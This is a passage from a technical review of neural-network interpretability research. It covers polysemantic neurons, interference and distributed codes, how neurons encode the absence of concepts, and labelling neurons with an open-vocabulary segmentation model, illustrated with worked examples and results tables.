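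The differences between models may come from training. BERT and GPT-2 had been trained to sort texts into these classes, and Haider and colleagues measured activations in the second-to-last layer, where such training should push the classes apart. Llama had no such training, and its classes overlap more. Overlap also depends on the layer. In GPT-2, the classes overlap heavily in the early layers, begin to separate around layers 5 and 6 of 12, and move further apart after that.

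A later study with some of the same authors found similar results in Gemma-2-2B, another model without task-specific training. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) scored each neuron from 0, if all concepts produce the same distribution of activations, to 1, if the distributions never overlap. The average neuron score ranged from 0.31 to 0.41 across five datasets, lower than for sparse autoencoder latents. If there were only two concepts, each with normally distributed activations, these averages would correspond to means roughly 0.75σ to 1σ apart, near the top row of the first table in this subsection. The comparison is loose because the datasets have four to 14 concepts and neurons varied widely, with some having clearly separate distributions and others having distributions that coincided completely. *Polysemy of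 Synthetic Neurons* (2025) also reports that a neuron's categories overlap across segments of its activation range rather than each occupying its own segment.

### Bell curves and dataset classes

The evidence for bands is the separation between the means. The bell shape of the curves, which Haider and colleagues also present as a finding, adds little. They report that, with a tolerance of 10%, at least 91% of Llama's neurons had approximately normal activations for each class in every dataset. But each number in a hidden state is the sum of contributions from many parts of the network, and a sum of many small, largely independent contributions tends to be normal whatever the contributions represent. Texts sorted into classes at random would probably produce bell curves too, all centered in the same place.

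Their definition of a polysemantic neuron is also broad. A neuron qualifies if its average absolute activation ranks near the top for more than one class, so a neuron with the same high activation on every text would count. GPT-2 neuron 675 comes close to this. It ranks in the top 5% for all four AG-News classes, but its activation distributions for them overlap completely, so it may not distinguish between them at all. Neuron 480, in the same group, has partly separate distributions and better fits the usual meaning of "polysemantic".

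The classes are broad categories of text, so a neuron could have a higher average on business stories because it responds to company names, numbers or a style of headline. Haider and colleagues looked at sample texts from the middle and edges of several ranges. For a Llama neuron associated with science and technology, texts near the mean were about microchips. Those near the upper edge mentioned subscription plans and a stock exchange, and those near the lower edge included a story about mice that could run like marathon racers. Another language model, Gemini Pro, identified the shared themes, but it received the class names and each group's position in the range, which may partly explain why it found a gradual change in topic.

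NeuronLens also can't identify a range that has no concept. Every labelled text belongs to some class, and each class's range covers nearly all of that class's activations. Together the ranges cover almost all of the neuron's activations on these texts, even if those activations are unrelated to the classes. To find an unmatched range, one would have to start from the activations and check which concepts occur in each range more often than their base rates predict.

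### Several descriptions for one neuron

When bands overlap, explanation methods need to sort a neuron's inputs by content instead of by activation. *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (Foote, 2024) does this using the separate products that the neuron adds up to get its activation. Each product is a number the neuron receives multiplied by the corresponding weight. These products can distinguish inputs that have the same activation. For example, the neuron from the start of this report, with weights of 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, has an activation of 0.666 whether it receives 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 or 1.9, −1 and 0. Nearly all of the activation comes from the third product in the first case and from the first product in the second.

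Foote applied this to GPT-2. For each neuron, Foote collected up to 100 examples that reached at least 75% of the neuron's highest known activation, then grouped examples with similar products without fixing the number of groups in advance. One neuron's examples formed six groups, two of which were about numbers of events. Another neuron had a main group that outnumbered a second one by almost 50 to 1, so a reader of the top 20 examples would probably have missed the second. All these groups lie in the same high range, so their bands overlap at least there. Foote also found that neurons often had related but distinct behaviours, so several groups don't necessarily mean several unrelated concepts.

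In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) take 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% of a neuron's activations, group them into five clusters by general meaning and have a language model describe each cluster. The descriptions of one GPT-2 XL neuron, which OpenAI had labelled possibly monosemantic, mentioned quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles.

This method returns five descriptions for every neuron, whether or not it responds to five concepts. To test them, Kopf and colleagues generated new texts to fit each description and used AUROC to check whether the neuron activated more strongly on these than on ordinary text. They also tested descriptions of randomly grouped sentences and descriptions taken from other neurons.

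| Descriptions | Best of five | Average of five |
|---|---|---|
| The neuron's own | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| From random sentences | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| From other neurons | 0.65 | 0.52 |

Taking the best of five descriptions raises the score expected by chance from 0.50 to between 0.65 and 0.68. The real descriptions still score higher, but mostly because of the best one. The other four average 0.60, compared with about 0.50 in both controls. This is evidence that the neurons respond to more than one kind of text, although most of the extra descriptions predict their activations only weakly.

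*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao et al., 2026) lets the number of descriptions vary. A language model first writes broad explanations of a neuron's strongest examples, then splits them into single conditions, such as "activates on the symbol #". A clustering algorithm groups conditions with similar wording, and the program picks one from each group. It then rewrites each one for up to five rounds, generating eight candidates per round and keeping whichever best predicts the neuron's activations.

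Liu and colleagues tested 200 frequently active neurons per layer in four layers each of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. Each neuron received 2.2 to 5.5 descriptions on average, depending on the layer. The correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.39 to 0.66, compared with 0.33 to 0.60 without the rewriting. Rewriting raised the correlation in all 12 layers, though some of the gain could be luck if the final scores come from the same texts used to choose among the candidates.

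These scores don't show that several descriptions work better than one, because both versions of NeuronScope use several. Liu and colleagues compare their descriptions with those of a single-description method only through side-by-side examples. The number of descriptions is also a doubtful measure of polysemanticity, because the program groups explanations by their wording instead of grouping the texts. One Llama neuron received three descriptions: the token "Rolla" (a town in Missouri), towns known for an institution or event, and towns anywhere in the world. The third includes the other two, so this neuron could well respond to a single concept.

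### Groups that do not hold up on new data

A clustering algorithm will divide almost any neuron's examples into groups, so finding groups is weak evidence that the neuron is polysemantic. If the groups are real, clustering a fresh sample should produce much the same groups, and each group's description should predict high activations on inputs not used to write it. If the concepts also occupy separate activation bands, each concept's activations on new inputs should fall mostly within the band whose bounds were fixed for it in advance. The concept should also be clearly more common in that band than in the dataset as a whole.

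Failure on any of these points would count against the polysemantic reading, provided the new data contain enough examples of each concept. This condition matters because BERT's neurons showed different patterns in different datasets. A pattern about song meanings may be missing from Wikipedia passages because few of them discuss songs. New questions about songs would be a fairer test, and if they failed to activate the neuron strongly, the pattern was probably an accident of the original sample.

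Groups that pass a test on new images may still belong to one broader concept. Cradles, buses and fire escapes would form three such stable groups for the neuron that detects vertical rails. The single description "vertical rails" would cover all three and also predict that the neuron responds to vertical rails on other objects.

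## Noise, interference and codes spread across many neurons

Some weak ranges don't divide into groups of related inputs at all, and it is tempting to call their activations noise. In the ordinary sense of the word, a trained network run without randomness has no noise, since all the variation in a neuron comes from differences between inputs. That variation can still look like noise for three reasons:

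- Unused variation: the activation changes from input to input, but nothing later in the network depends on the change.
- Interference: the neuron's activation includes traces of features other than its main one.
- Distributed code: the activation means little by itself but carries information in combination with other neurons.

### How interference fills the weak range

Superposition explains why a network would tolerate interference: the rarer the features, the more of them a layer can store. Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, calculate how far an ideal code could take this. Suppose a feature is absent a share *S* of the time, its strength takes *H* bits to specify when it is present, and a neuron can also carry *H* bits. The number of neurons needed per feature is then

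*R* = 1 − *S* + (1/*H*) × (−*S* log₂ *S* − (1 − *S*) log₂(1 − *S*))

For features that are absent 95% of the time and take 16 bits, *R* is 0.07, or about 15 features per neuron, so the features' directions have to overlap.

For example, suppose a neuron reads feature A with a weight of 1, 25 other features with a weight of +0.2, and another 25 with a weight of −0.2. Each feature is either present (1) or absent (0), independently of the others. A is present 1% of the time and each of the others 5%. The combined contribution of the other 50 features has a mean of 0 and a variance of 50 × 0.2² × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095, so its standard deviation is 0.31. If this contribution is roughly normal, activations are spread roughly normally around 1 when A is present and around 0 when it isn't.

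| Activation | Share of inputs without A | Share of inputs with A | How often A is present in the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | 0.5% | 74% | 61% |
| 0.3 to 0.8 | 16% | 25% | 1.5% |
| 0 to 0.3 | 33% | 1.1% | 0.03% |

The normal approximation is rough for the highest activations. If every weight is exactly ±0.2, activations can only be multiples of 0.2, and an exact count shows that A is present in 72% of activations above 0.8, or 41% of those at or above 0.8. The exact share for the weak range is between 0.03% and 0.05%.

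*A* is therefore a reasonable label for the top range but a useless one for the weak range, where A is about 30 times rarer than in the dataset as a whole. The 50 other features cause the weak activations, but no single concept matches them. Each feature with a positive weight is present in 5.6% of the weak activations, compared with a base rate of 5%, so its lift is only 1.1. As with the range made up of 30 objects, the search would return a default label even if its concept set contained all 50 features.

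A network can suppress some interference by adding a negative constant, called a bias, before the ReLU. With a bias of −0.5, the share of this neuron's nonzero activations in which A is present rises from about 2% to 15%. But the neuron then fails to activate in about 5% of the cases where A is present, and activates more weakly in the rest.

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, found such biases in small networks trained to recover 512 features from 64 numbers. Neurons that responded to a single feature had moderately negative biases, while the most polysemantic neurons had positive ones. Networks with very different numbers of single-feature neurons performed equally well. In one network with 1,024 neurons, 503 features each had one single-feature neuron and five had two. Overlap in a layer's input therefore doesn't force its neurons to be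 polysemantic, at least if there are more neurons than features.

Even the cleanest of these networks had about 64 neurons that responded to most features. Jermyn and colleagues worked out that these neurons together adjust how confident the network's output is, but a label search would find no concept for any of them.

The evidence of crowding in image networks is weaker. Zhou and colleagues tripled the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet variant from 256 to 768 neurons and found detectors for many more distinct concepts, with almost no change in accuracy. One would expect this if concepts had been sharing neurons, but a larger layer also has more chances to match a concept. A further increase to 1,024 or 2,048 neurons added few concepts.

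### Variation that later layers do not use

Some weak activations may have no effect because later layers filter them out. Stefan (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, tested this on the activation vectors passed between early layers of GPT-2. Moving a real vector in a random direction hardly changed the model's output until the vector had turned by about 40 degrees. When the starting vector was instead drawn at random with the same mean and covariance as real ones, the output began to change immediately.

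Stefan suggests that GPT-2 corrects small errors to keep interference from building up. If so, interference and unused variation can be the same activations, seen before and after the correction. But Stefan also warns that the result may have a trivial explanation, such as GPT-2 behaving oddly on unusual activations. The result also doesn't show that changes in any one neuron are harmless, because a random disturbance is spread across the whole list.

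In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) kept only about 50 of the strongest activations for each token in a layer of Gemma 3 4B, out of around 10,000 neurons, and set the rest to zero. The layer's output then matched the original less closely than a constant would have, and the model's predictions changed a lot. After they trained a single linear map to correct the output, the predictions were closer to the original model's than with transcoders, which are learned substitutes for the layer made of many rarely active features.

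The weaker activations clearly contribute to the layer's output, since removing them without a correction does so much damage. But a linear map that uses only the strongest activations can make up for most of what the weaker ones contribute to the predictions. The corrected output still differed considerably from the original, so part of that difference seems to matter little for predicting the next token.

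### A concept that two neurons carry together

A neuron can also look like noise because its information is useful only alongside another neuron's. Suppose a concept *C* is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and *N* is unrelated, normally distributed variation with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. Neuron 1's activation is *C* + *N*, and neuron 2's is *N*.

If neuron 1's activation is 20, then *N* is either 19 (if C is +1) or 21 (if C is −1). 19 is more likely than 21 by a factor of exp((21² − 19²)/200) = exp(0.4) = 1.49, so the probability that C is +1 rises from 50% to only 60%. Even in the top 0.5% of neuron 1's activations, C is +1 just 64% of the time, a lift of 1.3. Neuron 2's activation is unrelated to C, so its lift is 1 in every range, but subtracting it from neuron 1's activation gives C exactly.

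Guessing C from the sign of neuron 1 is right 54% of the time, and guessing from neuron 2 is right half the time. A later neuron that takes the difference between the two is always right. If a researcher sets neuron 2 to zero, that later neuron receives C + *N* and its accuracy drops to 54%, so a neuron that carries no information about C by itself can be essential for computing it.

The damage is also spread over neuron 2's whole range, except for activations between −1 and 1, which are too small to outweigh C. Masking the top 0.5% of its activations would change the answer on only 0.25% of inputs, while masking all its activations would change it on 46%.

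In a network without randomness, *N* is a function of the input. If *N* were the brightness of the image, neuron 2 could be labeled *bright*, but the label would leave out its role in computing C. If *N* were the sum of 50 small influences, as in the interference example, neuron 2 would have no good label, but the next layer could still use it to remove the interference from neuron 1.

Interference in one neuron can also be part of a distributed code for another feature. The 0.2 that feature B adds to a neuron for feature A makes A harder to read. But if B has no neuron of its own, the layer may represent B entirely through small contributions like this to many neurons.

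### Redundancy and the covariance spectrum

Marshall and Kirchner look for signs of distributed information in a layer's covariance matrix, which records how each pair of neurons varies together. Its eigenvalues, ordered from largest to smallest, measure how much variation lies along each of several perpendicular directions. A steep fall in the eigenvalues means that most of the variation lies in a few directions, which suggests that the neurons repeat one another, while a slower fall means that the layer uses more of the available directions.

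Marshall and Kirchner tested the link with dropout, a training method that switches off a random share of neurons at each step. With 20% dropout, a code with no redundancy would keep only 33% of its information after five layers, while a code that corrects errors could keep 80%. In an image network, more dropout did lead to steeper spectra. In GPT-2 XL, the eigenvalues fell more slowly than 1/*k* in every layer, where *k* is an eigenvalue's rank. They estimated these slopes only from the 10th to the 50th eigenvalue, so the slopes describe a small part of each spectrum.

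Researchers also can't tell from the spectrum which variation is noise. In the two-neuron example, the eigenvalues are 200.5 and 0.5. Almost all the variation lies in the direction that the neurons share, and C lies in the other direction, which has only 0.25%. A researcher who discarded that direction as noise would lose the information that the pair carries about C.

Marshall and Kirchner also had GPT-4 describe random mixtures of GPT-2 XL's neurons. Scores for single neurons were lowest about two thirds of the way through the network, and the mixtures did best in the same layers. This is consistent with information being spread across more neurons there. But a good description of a mixture doesn't show that the network uses the mixture, just as the patterns in BERT's random directions didn't show that BERT uses those directions.

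### Rotating a layer

Bau and colleagues deliberately created a distributed code by rotating AlexNet's neurons into random mixtures, which matched far fewer concepts than the neurons did. A next layer that reverses the rotation gives exactly the same output, so most of the lost labels correspond to concepts that are still in the layer but no longer line up with single units.

Zhou and colleagues checked whether a network can also learn from the mixtures. They froze the lower layers of an AlexNet, then reset and retrained the top ones, once on the original units and once on rotated ones. Accuracy was 51.9% with the original units and 51.7% with the rotated ones. They also found that the top images for some mixtures, such as one that detects heads, looked as consistent as those for a neuron, although the mixture's IoU over the whole dataset was lower.

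*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) points to the activation function to explain why trained neurons line up with concepts, even if a rotated layer works equally well. A ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so the next layer can undo a reordering of the neurons or a rescaling by positive factors. The next layer can't undo a general rotation applied before the ReLU. Training may therefore treat the neurons' own directions differently from mixtures of them.

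The paper tested this by repeating the rotation experiment on three image networks. In an ordinary ResNet-50, rotation reduced the number of interpretable units. In a ResNet-50 without the ReLU at the end of each block, the number stayed the same, and in ConvNeXt, which also lacks an activation function there, it rose. Before rotation, both of these networks had far fewer interpretable units than the ordinary ResNet-50. The lack of an activation function may also explain the BERT result, because the values in BERT's final layer do not pass through one individually either.

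The same paper joined the first half of one small image network to the second half of another, trained separately. When the connection could only reorder and rescale neurons, accuracy was within 10 percentage points of the original networks' accuracy at all but one layer. When it could also mix neurons, accuracy was nearly as high as in the originals. Many neurons therefore seem to have a close counterpart in the other network, but some information matches only between groups of neurons.

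### Untuned neurons in the brain

Neuroscientists have a similar problem with "untuned" neurons, whose average firing rate doesn't depend on the stimulus. Zylberberg (2017), in *Untuned but not irrelevant*, used calculations and brain recordings to show that such neurons can add considerably to the information in a group. As in the two-neuron example, this is because an untuned neuron that shares variation with a tuned one helps to separate that variation from the signal. Leavitt, Pieper and colleagues (2017), in *Correlated variability modifies working memory fidelity in primate prefrontal neuronal ensembles*, found that correlations between neurons can also make a group's representation of a remembered item more accurate.

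A neuron can also seem untuned because researchers measured the wrong thing. In *Spike-timing-dependent ensemble encoding by non-classically responsive cortical neurons* (2019), Insanally, Carcea and colleagues recorded 177 neurons in rats that had learned to respond to one tone and ignore others. The average firing rates of 60% of the neurons had no clear relation to the task. But the intervals between these neurons' spikes carried information about the tone and the rat's choice, both in single neurons and in small groups.

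Untuned neurons may be less useful than tuned ones. *Population coding in mouse visual cortex* reports that in larger groups, sharply tuned neurons contribute more information than broadly tuned ones. In *Stimulus information guides the emergence of behavior-related signals in primary somatosensory cortex*, researchers added neurons to a decoder in order from least to most informative. Information about the stimulus tended to rise throughout, but the gain from learning became substantial only when the decoder included at least 90% of the neurons, so most of that gain was probably in the most informative tenth.

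The comparison with artificial networks is limited because a brain's responses vary even when the stimulus is the same. But the arithmetic of cancelling shared variation still applies, whatever causes the variation.

### The case for single neurons

Some recent work suggests that distributed codes are less of an obstacle than many researchers had assumed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons that Llama 3.1 8B uses to match a verb to its subject, as in "the parents are". They ranked neurons by estimated effect, kept the highest-ranked ones and replaced all other neurons' activations with their averages. Keeping about 200 neurons, counted separately at each position in the text, preserved almost all of the model's preference for the right verb. When the researchers instead replaced these neurons' activations with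 their averages, the preference almost disappeared.

Arora and colleagues needed circuits about 100 times as large when they used the layer's outputs, which mix its neurons together, instead of the neurons themselves. As in the rotation experiment, the activation function acts on the neurons but not on the mixed outputs.

They also found a neuron in the chat version of the model that seems to help it name a capital. On questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", changing this neuron's activation could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 examples.

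These results concern narrow tasks. Replacing the other neurons with their averages also keeps whatever those averages contribute, so the test shows only that the variation in those neurons matters little for this task. For the Dallas question, 257 neurons had a large estimated effect, and the researchers picked out 23 of them with particularly meaningful descriptions. The rest may be harder to explain one at a time.

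Shabalin and Piotrowski make a broader argument based on 13 transcoders trained on language models, in which they looked for features whose weights closely match those of a single neuron. In late layers, such features often accounted for about half or more of all feature activations. When the researchers trained a transcoder twice from different random starting points, most of the features that appeared both times usually matched a neuron. Features without a matching neuron were less stable and accounted for little of the transcoder's agreement with the original layer.

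But this evidence is mostly about strong activations. In an automated test of how well a unit's examples belong together, neurons scored about as well as transcoder features on their strongest activations. When the examples came from the whole range, neurons' scores dropped noticeably. Matches were also much rarer in early layers. Based on informal checks, Shabalin and Piotrowski believe low activations can be just as interpretable, but they didn't study them.

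Their case studies include both kinds of code. Llama 3.1 8B's addition depends heavily on 28 neurons in one layer, and removing the matching transcoder features' contributions lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. In Gemma 3 4B, translating the Russian word for "red" activated three polysemantic neurons and no dedicated *red* neuron, but transcoder features that combined two to four neurons isolated the colour.

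They also tested neurons on 1,500 two-word phrases. The best neurons separated texts with a phrase from those without it almost perfectly, with an average AUROC of 0.988. Yet the text that activated the chosen neuron most strongly almost never contained the phrase. A rare phrase can rank above nearly all other text and still account for few of a neuron's activations, so a high decoding score isn't enough to justify labeling the neuron with that phrase.

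Single neurons match concepts less well in TabPFN, a different kind of network that makes predictions from tables of data. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) compared TabPFN's neurons with medical diagnoses and found that most had no strong or selective link to any of them. The best neuron was significantly linked to a diagnosis in two of four tasks. However, the paper measured the lists of numbers between layers, where there is less reason to expect single units to match concepts.

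### Predictions for ablation and joint decoding

Ablation tests whether the network uses an activation. Joint decoding, in which researchers train a classifier to predict a concept from several neurons, tests whether the information is there. The explanations differ in what they predict for a weak range:

| Explanation | Masking the range | Joint decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Unused variation | The output stays the same | The range may add information, but the network doesn't use it |
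| Interference | Small, scattered changes, or none if later layers filter it out | The interfering features are as easy to decode without the neuron |
| Distributed code | Worse performance on a concept that the neuron doesn't match by itself | Adding the neuron improves accuracy, even if it is at chance alone |
| Single-neuron code for an unlisted concept | Worse performance on one consistent kind of input | Once someone has marked the concept, the neuron does nearly as well alone as with others |

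Shuffling can help confirm a distributed code. If a researcher shuffles neuron 2's activations among inputs with the same value of C, the neuron's distribution for each value of C stays the same, but subtracting its activations no longer removes *N*. The best accuracy from the pair then drops from 100% to 54%.

Redundancy complicates the ablation test. If a third neuron also had the activation *N* and the next layer averaged it with neuron 2, masking either one would do less damage than masking both. A small effect from masking one neuron is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't use that neuron's variation, especially if the network was trained with dropout.

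A decoder's failure to find information also doesn't show that the information is absent. Marshall and Kirchner argue that very efficient codes may be hard to read, and that for some tasks, no fast decoder could read the optimal code under standard cryptographic assumptions. A simple classifier can miss information that later layers use, and it can also find information that they don't use.

Most of the available evidence on ResNet18's lowest activation range comes from ablation. Some predictions changed when La Rosa and colleagues masked this range, which suggests that its variation is not wholly unused, unless near ties between classes explain the changes. The range could still reflect either interference or a code distributed across many neurons. Decoding from many neurons jointly, with and without their weak activations, would help to tell these apart.

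## Absent concepts and concepts missing from the vocabulary

An activation range can look empty even though its activations have a clear meaning. A concept may inhibit the neuron, so that its presence lowers the activation, or the inputs in the range may share a concept that isn't on the list of candidate labels. A search for the best-overlapping label will miss inhibiting concepts because it only tests for concepts that occur with high activation, and it will miss unlisted concepts because it can only return labels from the list.

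### How a neuron encodes an absence

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, define an encoded absence by what happens when a concept is added to an input. Let *f*(*x*, 1) be a neuron's activation on input *x* with the concept present, and *f*(*x*, 0) its activation on the same input without it. The neuron encodes the concept's absence, in the context of that input, if

*f*(*x*, 1) < *f*(*x*, 0)

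Such a neuron needs a negative weight from a neuron that detects the concept. It also needs positive input, or it would never be active. This input can come from another concept, from an average over the previous layer or from a constant bias.

Suppose a neuron that helps to recognise Irish setters adds the activation of a setter detector and subtracts that of a spaniel detector:

| Image | Setter detector | Spaniel detector | Sum | Activation after ReLU |
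|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view of a setter | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Setter next to a spaniel | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Blurred setter | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Kitchen | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Spaniel | 0 | 4 | −4 | 0 |

The spaniel is evidence against a setter and the kitchen is irrelevant, but the ReLU turns both sums into zero. No method that reads activations after the ReLU can tell the two apart. Hesse and colleagues point out that this includes Oikarinen and Weng's linear explanations, which otherwise cover the whole range. Clustered Compositional Explanations excludes zero activations, so the spaniel would not appear in any of its five ranges.

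Inhibition also makes the weak range harder to label. An activation of 1 could come from a blurred setter or from a clear one next to a spaniel. If images with both dogs are common, the search may return *setter AND spaniel*, which suggests that the neuron detects the pair even though the spaniel lowers its activation.

### Activation functions that keep negative values

DenseNet161's last layer has no ReLU, so it preserves negative values. The most negative range there was nearly always labeled with a specific concept. This is consistent with those concepts inhibiting the neurons, but overlap alone can't show that they do.

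Many language models use an activation function called SiLU or Swish, which multiplies a neuron's input sum by a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks as the sum falls. As the sum falls below zero, the output drops to about −0.28 and then rises back towards zero. Sums of −0.5 and −2.5 both become −0.19, and a sum of −10 becomes −0.0005. Very strong inhibition is therefore hard to distinguish from irrelevance here too.

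*Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) reports that reversing the sign of these small negative values in a selected 2% of neurons raised a language model's perplexity from 6.50 to 2,277. Setting the values to zero raised perplexity less, so much of the increase may come from misleading input to later layers rather than from lost information.

A gated neuron multiplies its SiLU output by a second weighted sum, which can be negative. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) points out that such neurons can have both strongly negative and strongly positive activations. Reversing the signs of both the second sum's weights and the neuron's output weights leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. The sign of an activation therefore doesn't indicate whether a concept is present or absent, and a labelling method should cover both ends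 of the range.

### A motion detector that standard methods misread

Flies have neurons that respond to motion in one direction, but only if there is no motion in the opposite direction. This helps a fly distinguish something moving past it from an approaching predator, whose outline expands both ways. Hesse and colleagues hand-built a small convolutional network that works the same way. Its first layer detects left-to-right and right-to-left motion between two video frames. One output subtracts the right-to-left signal from the left-to-right signal, and another averages the two.

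They then applied two standard explanation methods. Attribution scores how much each pixel contributed to an output, and feature visualization shows which inputs activate a neuron most. For the subtracting output, both methods showed only left-to-right motion, so anyone relying on them would miss half of the mechanism, even in a network this small.

Each method needs only a small change to reveal the inhibition:

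- Non-target attribution explains a class's output on images from other classes. A photograph of a setter rarely contains a spaniel, so it has no spaniel pixels that could receive a negative share. A photograph of a spaniel does.
- Feature visualization by minimization looks for inputs that give the neuron the lowest value before its activation function.

Both changes revealed the right-to-left motion. But negative attributions also occur without a particular inhibiting concept, because attribution is noisy. In ResNet-50, the average negative attribution was 178 on images chosen for their inhibiting patches and 112 on random images, so the raw number means little without the random-image average for comparison.

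An encoded absence may also be useless to the network. Hesse and colleagues trained a tiny network to detect whether an image contained a green pixel. The *no green* output learned a negative weight from green, as expected. But the *green* output also learned a negative weight from the other colours, even though those colours carried no information about the answer.

### Inhibition in ImageNet networks

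To look for encoded absences in full-sized networks, Hesse and colleagues took the 100 images that most strongly activated each neuron in the last layer before the classifier. They pasted a 48 × 48 pixel patch into a random corner of each image and measured the neuron's average activation again. To inhibit the neuron, they used patches from among the eight in the ImageNet validation images that activated it least.

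| Network | No patch added | Random patch | Most activating patch | Least activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 3.88 | 0.94 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.24 |

In the two convolutional networks, the least activating patches removed 68% and 83% of the activation, while random patches removed about a tenth. The effect was significant for all 512 neurons in VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 in ViT-B/16. In ResNet-50, the effect was also large in the first group of layers but much smaller in the middle ones.

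Hesse and colleagues conclude that most neurons encode absences, which is right by their definition, but the definition is easy to satisfy. It allows a concept to be any family of input patterns with the same effect on a neuron, whether or not the patterns look alike. Almost any neuron with some negative weights will have patches that lower its activation, and searching a huge number of patches for the lowest activations will find them. An untrained network would probably pass the same test, so the counts show that inhibition is common but not that neurons learned to detect the absence of particular things.

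The better evidence for learned absences comes from individual neurons. In ResNet-50, one neuron important for recognising Border collies was most active on patches of Border collies and least active on Leonbergers, another breed. Hesse and colleagues found the same pattern in other neurons, where closely related classes inhibited each other. However, for each example they chose three of the eight least activating patches by hand. The full sets of eight for two of the neurons contain several concepts, so a neuron can be polysemantic in what inhibits it as well as in what activates it.

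They also tested whether inhibition changes predictions. Pasting eight inhibiting patches around the border changed 84% of ResNet-50's correct predictions, compared with 8% for random patches. Most of this effect isn't due to inhibition, because a patch showing another animal also adds evidence for that animal. When they allowed the patches only to lower activations, the inhibiting patches changed 8.2% of predictions and the random patches 3.5%. The difference is still clear, even though the patches were chosen to inhibit just one neuron per image.

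### Why NOT in a formula is different

The search adds *NOT kitchen* to the label *dog* whenever leaving out kitchens improves the overlap. This can happen because dogs in kitchens are small or poorly lit, even if kitchens have no effect on the neuron, so the label *dog AND NOT kitchen* does not necessarily record inhibition.

Hesse and colleagues checked this by pasting in patches of the concepts that followed NOT in Mu and Andreas's formulas. VGG19 neurons with such formulas had an average activation of 2.51 with these patches and 2.53 with random patches. ResNet-50 showed no difference. So on average, the excluded concepts don't inhibit the neuron.

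### A network that relied on a missing patch

Overlooking an encoded absence can have practical consequences. In one set of skin photographs, harmless lesions often appear next to a coloured sticker, and networks learn to use the sticker as a shortcut. Hesse and colleagues exaggerated this problem by adding a coloured patch to all of the benign training images and none of the malignant ones.

A common remedy is to penalise the network during training if the patch receives much attribution for the *benign* output. They added a second penalty for the *malignant* output on the same images, which is non-target attribution. The table shows accuracy on new images:

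| Training | Benign, with patch | Benign, no patch | Malignant, with patch | Malignant, no patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 100% | 4% | 0% | 99% |
| Penalty for *benign* only | 96% | 66% | 17% | 88% |
| Both penalties | 91% | 74% | 43% | 88% |

With only the usual penalty, the network still used the absence of a patch as evidence of malignancy. The second penalty reduced this reliance, and average accuracy on images without patches rose to 81%, the same as for a network trained without the bias. Hesse and colleagues conclude that their method removed the bias.

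That conclusion is too strong. The second penalty clearly helps, but adding a patch to malignant images still lowered accuracy from 88% to 43%, so the network still uses patches as evidence against malignancy. A test on images without patches can't detect this.

### Using a segmentation model to extend the vocabulary

The other possibility is that the range matches a concept that nobody put on the list. Extending a human-annotated dataset is expensive, because someone has to mark the new concept in every image. The open-vocabulary method of La Rosa and Gilpin avoids this by leaving the marking to a segmentation model:

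1. The user writes one or more lists of concepts. For birds, separate lists might cover species, colours and body parts.
2. For each list, the model assigns every pixel to the concept that fits it best. This gives a mask for each concept.
3. The method finds the best formula for each of five activation ranges, as in Clustered Compositional Explanations.
4. The user inspects the result, adds or removes concepts, and runs the model again on any list that has changed.

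Users need a way to tell which concepts are missing. La Rosa and Gilpin start with part of a label, such as the concepts on which two methods agree. They collect the images where the neuron is active in the chosen range but this partial label doesn't hold, and highlight the active regions. They compare these with images where the disputed concept is present, the neuron is active and the full label holds. For the neuron labeled *trade name*, this comparison suggested adding *shop* and *shop window*.

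Labels usually leave much of the activity unexplained. In the highest activation range of the ResNet18 neurons, the labels cover an average of only 21% of the active positions, and in 69% of the images with activity in that range, the label and the activity do not overlap at all. However, the procedure favours images with large active regions, so it could easily miss a small object that explains the activity in many of the other images.

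### Agreement with human annotations

La Rosa and Gilpin compared the model's masks with human ones on Ade20K, using the same concepts and the same 512 neurons:

| Range | IoU with human masks | IoU with model masks | Concepts shared by the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.219 | 0.212 | 86% |
| 2 | 0.132 | 0.130 | 91% |
| 3 | 0.102 | 0.105 | 82% |
| 4 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 70% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.070 | 0.079 | 56% |

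The average scores are similar in every range, but almost half of the concepts differ in the highest one. Some differences are minor, such as a neuron labeled *CD player* with human masks and *video player* with the model's. Others come from the model's errors, such as marking vertical tanks as arcade machines. In 19% of cases, the differing concepts rarely or never appeared together in the images that activated the neuron. La Rosa and Gilpin attribute many of these cases to missing concepts, especially visual patterns.

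The design of the segmentation model also causes errors. It has to assign every pixel to something on the list, so an object with no suitable name gets an unsuitable one. Adding *background* or *other* helps only if the model learned to use such categories in training. If a list contains both *animal* and *cat*, the model can give each cat only one of the two labels. Adding a concept can also change the masks of unrelated concepts on the same list.

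These models learned mainly from named objects, often through phrases such as "a photo of a dog", so they are less reliable for patterns and other abstract concepts. A user who typed *vertical rails* to explain Mu and Andreas's neuron might get poor masks and wrongly conclude that the concept didn't fit.

### Chance matches in a large vocabulary

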